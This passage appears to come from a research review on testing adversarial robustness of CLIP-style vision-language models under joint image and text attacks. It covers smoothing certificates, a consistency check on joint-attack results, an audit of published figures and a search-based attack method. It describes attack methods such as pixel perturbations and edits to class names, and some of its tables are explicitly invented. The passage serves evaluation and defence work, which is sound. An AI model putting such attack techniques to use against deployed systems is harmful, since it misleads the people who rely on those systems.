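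The radii look much larger than those for ImageNet mainly because of the decision threshold. The smoothed classifier returns "unsafe" if the probability of that label exceeds 0.0046%, whereas a majority vote requires 50%. With σ = 1 and p = 0.5, image-only smoothing certifies a radius of 3.91 at the lower threshold and zero under a majority vote.

Certification took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 graphics card, nearly all of it spent running the classifier on 10,000 noisy pairs. Image-only smoothing took 156 seconds. The loss of accuracy depended on where the text noise was added. On examples that the model classified correctly without noise, accuracy at σ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 was 93.99% with noise only on the added tokens and 33.81% with noise throughout the text.

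### Adapting the hybrid certificate to K prompts

For zero-shot classification, the noise would have to be applied to the class names, which resembles the second, more damaging case. The certificate would also need a majority threshold, with "true class" and "any other class" as the two possible answers.

Token replacement fails for one-token names. With CLIP's vocabulary and 100,000 samples, the formula can't guarantee a probability above β once the attacker has replaced the name. A majority vote requires β to exceed one half, so the noise would replace the name with a random token in more than half the copies. If the attacker may replace all ten names in a list, the limit is roughly β¹⁰, so β would have to exceed 0.93, and hardly any correct names would remain.

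Noise on single characters would suit misspellings better, but insertions and deletions shift the letters that follow, so the token-by-token calculation would have to be rederived. The hybrid certificate also has to hold for every classifier with the same p, so it can't use the fact that CLIP encodes each prompt separately or that only two edits matter for a given image vector. The strict vote uses both facts, which makes it more promising for short names and a budget of one character per name.

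## Checking and reporting a joint result

A joint attacker may leave either input alone. If R is robust accuracy against the best possible attacker at fixed budgets, then

R(joint) ≤ min[R(image), R(text)].

Real attacks are incomplete searches, so measured accuracies can break this rule. When they do, the joint attack missed errors that a simpler attack found, and the joint figure overstates the model's robustness. This check, called the superset test, needs no extra computation if all three attacks used the same model, photographs and budgets. Passing it doesn't prove that the joint attack is strong.

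A tester can enforce the rule by counting a photograph as robust only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and under each of the three attacks. The invented results below show why this matters.

| Photograph | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
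| 3 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | yes |

Each attack leaves accuracy at 80%, so the joint attack passes the superset test. But only two of the five photographs survive every attack, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

That 40% is for an attacker who can choose new class names for each photograph. If all photographs share one list, the tester should count separately for each list and take the lowest accuracy. With the clean list, only photograph 2 fails, which leaves 80%. With the edited list, photographs 3 and 4 fail, which leaves 60%. Accuracy under a shared list is therefore 60%.

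Published percentages give only a range for the share of photographs that survive both the image attack and the text attack. If every photograph that survives an attack was also classified correctly without one, that share is at least R(image) + R(text) − clean accuracy. For MMCoA on ImageNet, the minimum is 46.58 + 41.34 − 67.79, or 20.13%, and the maximum is 41.34%. Narrowing that range requires results for each photograph.

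### Auditing the published figures

Zhou and colleagues report the accuracy of four models on four datasets, with clean inputs and under image, text and joint attacks. In five of these 16 cases, accuracy was higher under the joint attack, which attacks each input separately, than under the image attack alone. The same happened in three more cases in their ablation, which trains CLIP with one MMCoA loss at a time.

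| Dataset | Training | Image attack | Joint attack | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 9.32% | 11.65% | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean data | 63.93% | 64.39% | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean data | 6.53% | 7.74% | 1.21 |
| TinyImageNet | None | 1.93% | 2.18% | 0.25 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.79% | 1.80% | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Attacked prompts only | 9.90% | 10.62% | 0.72 |
| TinyImageNet | Attacked prompts only | 0.92% | 1.72% | 0.80 |
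| ImageNet | Attacked prompts only | 3.14% | 8.01% | 4.87 |

The remaining 16 of the 24 results pass. All eight failures come from the twelve models that never trained on attacked images.

Co-Attack fails by a wider margin. On CIFAR-10, undefended CLIP kept 39.72% accuracy under Co-Attack, more than four times its accuracy under the image-only attack. In six of the twelve Co-Attack tests of models on their own dataset, accuracy was higher than under the image-only attack. Zhou and colleagues report using 100 steps for this test but don't give the pixel budget. The comparison is fair at either 1/255, their usual budget, or 2/255, which they used for retrieval, because a larger budget only gives the attacker more options.

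Three explanations are plausible, and they fit different parts of the data.

Cancellation between the two changes fits the separate attack and explains why only models not trained on attacked images fail the test. After the image attack, undefended CLIP misclassifies 90.68% of CIFAR-10, so a text edit has many errors it could accidentally correct and few correct answers it could make wrong. Correcting 2.6% of the errors would account for the whole excess. For the model trained only on attacked prompts, the corresponding figure on ImageNet is about 5%. Text edits may also correct some errors in robust models, but make a larger number of correct answers wrong.

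The loss function that Zhang and colleagues designed is a better explanation for the Co-Attack result. It ignores the rival classes, which probably matters most when there are only ten classes. This can't explain the separate attack's failures, because the image part of that attack uses the true label and all the class prompts.

Run-to-run variation could account for the small excesses. Two of Zhou and colleagues' tables report undefended CLIP under the same joint attack. It scores 11.65% and 10.36% on CIFAR-10, 2.42% and 3.13% on CIFAR-100, 2.18% and 0.69% on TinyImageNet, and 1.80% and 1.75% on ImageNet. These differences of up to 1.5 points are large enough to explain most of the failures, but not the excesses of 2.33 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.87 points on ImageNet. If the second figure in each pair is used, undefended CLIP passes on TinyImageNet but still fails on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

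Some of this variation comes from differences in setup rather than chance. Clean accuracy on TinyImageNet is 59.46% in one table and 57.90% in another, although both figures are for CLIP with no further training and no attack. The images, class names or preprocessing must have differed. To isolate cancellation, a tester could save the attacked images and classify the same files with the clean and edited lists of class names, so that any difference in the results would come from the words.

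MMCoA also has two joint scores on ImageNet after training on the full dataset, 30.02% in one table and 22.89% in another, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference. A change in the attack is an unlikely cause, because the scores for TeCoA and clean fine-tuning are identical in both tables. MMCoA's clean accuracy also differs (67.79% and 66.59%), which suggests that the two joint scores come from different training runs or from different stages of one run.

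The next table uses the lowest accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report for each fully trained model under any attack. It assumes that Co-Attack used 1/255.

| Dataset | CLIP | Clean fine-tuning | TeCoA | MMCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.32% (image) | 58.48% (Co-Attack) | 79.53% (separate) | 84.52% (separate) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.42% (separate) | 6.53% (image) | 44.34% (separate) | 55.13% (separate) |
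| TinyImageNet | 0.46% (Co-Attack) | 1.00% (Co-Attack) | 17.94% (Co-Attack) | 22.88% (Co-Attack) |
| ImageNet | 0.79% (image) | 3.47% (separate) | 11.96% (separate) | 30.02% or 22.89% (separate) |

The finding that image-side training leaves a model vulnerable to joint attacks still holds after the audit. TeCoA scores 41.47% on ImageNet under the image attack and 11.96% under the joint attack, and a stronger joint attack could only widen that gap. MMCoA also still leads TeCoA in the measured results on all four datasets, although its lead on ImageNet may be 11 points instead of 18. However, both models' scores are upper limits on their accuracy under joint attack, so a better attack could change the size of the lead or even reverse it.

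The absolute joint scores are much less reliable. MMCoA's 30.02% on ImageNet means that about 70% of the photographs in that run fail under some permitted attack, and the rest could still fail under a permitted attack that wasn't tried.

### Other ways a result can mislead

The superset test also applies to clean accuracy, because an attacker may leave everything unchanged. Some test-time defences fail it. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested the counterattack defence of Xing and colleagues on eight specialised datasets. When they applied it to every image, accuracy was 21.3% on clean images and 70.9% on attacked ones, so an attacker who knew about the defence could have submitted the original photographs.

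Malik and colleagues computed their attacks against undefended CLIP and then added the defence. They consider this realistic because attackers would work from the public model and not know what an operator had added. The test does measure protection against such attackers, but the defence moves each image's vector away from its original position, which helps if that position is wrong and hurts if it is right.

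Their own method applies the counterattack only if strong random noise moves the image vector by more than 0.85. Accuracy is then 73.2% on clean images and 69.6% on attacked ones, so the result passes the test. An attacker who knew the rule could search for an image that causes an error and whose vector moves by less than 0.85 under noise. An attack on undefended CLIP doesn't include this limit on movement, so passing the test doesn't show that no such image exists. Nie and colleagues found that the original counterattack improved robustness only marginally under APGD at 4/255, the pixel budget that Malik and colleagues also used.

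*FPT-Noise* (2025) describes another test-time defence and tests it against an attacker who doesn't know about it, using a short attack of ten PGD steps at 1/255. It reports an average gain of 52.41 points in robust accuracy over undefended CLIP, with a loss of 1.12 points in clean accuracy. The study also runs AutoAttack, which is stronger, but this doesn't make the attacker aware of the defence. If an attack has too few steps, accuracy keeps falling when the tester doubles the number of steps or adds random starts. The tester should continue until accuracy stops falling, for the defended model as well as for plain CLIP.

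Testing at only one small budget can hide how quickly a defence fails as the budget grows. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests TTE, a defence that combines the model's answers for several transformed copies of an image. TTE had the highest clean accuracy in the comparison, but its robust accuracy was below 10% by 4/255 and near zero at 16/255. Testing at a large budget also helps check the attack, because if accuracy stays high when the attacker can alter the pixels almost without limit, the attack probably doesn't work.

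Comparing figures from different budgets can reverse a ranking. Cui and colleagues trained and tested each method at four budgets and averaged the results over 16 datasets:

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 38.43% | 26.33% | 18.87% | 13.95% |
| TRAG | 44.39% | 35.09% | 28.12% | 22.18% |

TRAG outperforms TeCoA at every budget, but a reader who compared TeCoA's figure at 1/255 in one paper with TRAG's at 2/255 in another would conclude the opposite. Text budgets are even harder to compare because Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow one changed character, Zhou and colleagues allow one replaced token, and no conversion exists between the two.

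*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranks models only within groups that share the task, budget, attack settings, test images and scoring rule. For PGD comparisons, it also keeps only the images that every model in the group classifies correctly without an attack. This separates robustness from clean accuracy, which can fall a long way during training. In tests by Cui and colleagues, TeCoA's mean clean accuracy was 56.31% after training at 1/255 and 37.45% after training at 4/255. However, the filter leaves only the easier images, and adding a poor model to the group removes more of the hard ones.

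The ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy can mislead when clean accuracy is low. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes, MMCoA scored 17.87% on clean images and 14.07% under joint attack. It kept 79% of its clean accuracy, but random guessing would score about 10%. A model that labeled every image "forest" would keep 100%. Readers therefore need both accuracies, not just the ratio.

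Averaging over datasets also distorts the result, because a dataset with ten common classes is usually much easier than one with a hundred similar ones. MMCoA averages 22.00% accuracy under joint attack across 15 datasets, but two of them, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, contribute 44% of the summed accuracy. The median is 15.59%, and accuracy is 1.53% on Country211, where the model has to name the country where a photograph was taken. Results for each dataset, listed with the number of classes, are more informative than the mean or the median.

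Edits that rename a class are the hardest problem to detect from accuracy alone. Changing "cat" to "car" raises the error count just as a misspelling that the text encoder fails to recognise would. The edited list of class names shows which kind of edit was made, but few papers print it. A useful control is to ask people to classify the clean photographs using the edited names. If they make the same errors as the model, the attack has changed the classification task itself.

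### Searching for failures in each input

Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, apply one search procedure to image, text and joint changes. Their method, MoST, tests generative models rather than zero-shot classifiers. Each model receives a photograph and an instruction and must write the coordinates of boxes around named objects. The October 2026 study covers versions of Qwen, Kimi, InternVL and Nemotron.

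MoST treats the model as a black box and uses no gradients. The image changes include blur, compression, fog and covered patches. The text changes include odd spacing, synonyms, words that sound alike ("ella font" for "elephant") and irrelevant text around the instruction. Each kind of change has a severity between 0 and 1, and the severities together may not exceed a total budget of 1. The search then works as follows:

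1. It creates 50 random combinations of changes within the budget.
2. It runs the model on each and scores three things: how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, how far the pixels have moved, and how far the meaning of the instruction has moved according to a separate text encoder.
3. It keeps the combinations that offer the best compromises, mixes and varies them, and repeats this for up to 100 generations.
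4. It stops early once the overlap is at most 0.25 and both changes are below fixed limits.

Weissl and colleagues run this search three times for each photograph, changing only the image, only the text, or both, to compare how sensitive each model is to each kind of change. On photographs with a single object, image changes made Qwen misplace the box in 4.2% of cases, text changes in 43.2% and joint changes in 52.6%. InternVL was vulnerable to all three. Kimi often returned output that a program couldn't read, which a single failure rate would have counted together with misplaced boxes.

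Joint changes had the highest or equal-highest success rate in 11 of 16 combinations of model and scene type, and text changes alone had the highest in the other five. Those five fail the superset test, since the joint search could have used all its allowed changes on the text. Most of the gaps are too small to be statistically significant. In the clearest case, counting empty and unreadable output as failures, text changes succeeded against Nemotron on all the single-object photographs, while joint changes succeeded on 84.4%. The joint search has more combinations to explore and evidently missed some that worked.

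Joint changes had more of an advantage in size, needing significantly smaller text edits than text-only attacks in 12 of the 16 combinations. To compare such cases, Weissl and colleagues compute a score by multiplying the relative loss of overlap by one minus the average size of the image and text changes. For example, if overlap falls from 0.8 to 0.2 with an image change of 0.1 and a text change of 0.2, the score is 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.64.

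However, the averaging favours joint attacks. An image change of 0.2 on its own gives a factor of 0.80. Adding a text change of 0.02 lowers the average to 0.11 and raises the factor to 0.89, although the attacker has changed more. Weissl and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could change the comparison. Reporting the image and text changes separately is safer.

They also asked people to do the task with the altered inputs, the kind of control that class-name attacks need. Across the four models, raters found 60.2% to 75.9% of the cases understandable enough to attempt. On those cases, their boxes overlapped the true ones by 0.47 to 0.54 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. Agreement between raters was only 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Raters in a study of edited class names should agree more, because it is easier to judge whether "trxck" still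 means "truck".

### A model report

The two tables below show what a complete report could contain. All the entries and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test set | 10,000 photographs, 100 classes, one template |
| Image budget | ε = 1/255 |
| Text budget | k = 1 character per class name, no new English words |
| Who may edit the names | A supplier, who may edit all 100 |
| Number of lists | One for all photographs, chosen on 2,000 other photographs |
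| Attacker's knowledge | Both encoders and any test-time defence |
| Image attack | APGD-CE and APGD-t, 100 steps, three random starts |
| Text attack | Heuristic search over all permitted one-character edits |
| Separate attack | Pixels computed against the clean list |
| Coordinated attack | Pixels computed against the edited list |
| Validity check | Three people per name: does it still mean the same class? |
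| Variation | At most 0.3 points between three complete runs |

| Model | Clean | Image | Text | Joint, separate | Joint, coordinated | Joint, combined | Edits judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 64.0% | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 94% |
| Robust image encoder | 58.0% | 34.0% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 95% |
| Both encoders robust | 57.0% | 33.0% | 47.0% | 27.0% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 91% |

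The "combined" column reports the lowest accuracy over the shared lists of class names. For each list, a photograph counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pixel change tried with that list. Before measuring accuracy, the tester replaced each edit that the raters rejected with the most damaging valid one.

In the undefended row, the separate attack fails the superset test (1.5% against 1.2%), and the combined score corrects this. The two robust models score almost the same under image attack, but the second is eight points ahead in the combined column. Reporting only the separate attack would have overstated both models' robustness by six points.

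Other researchers can recompute the combined column if the tester publishes the edited lists of class names and every predicted class. Testing three versions of each of 10,000 photographs with two lists produces 60,000 predictions per model, which take up about 60 kilobytes at one byte each.
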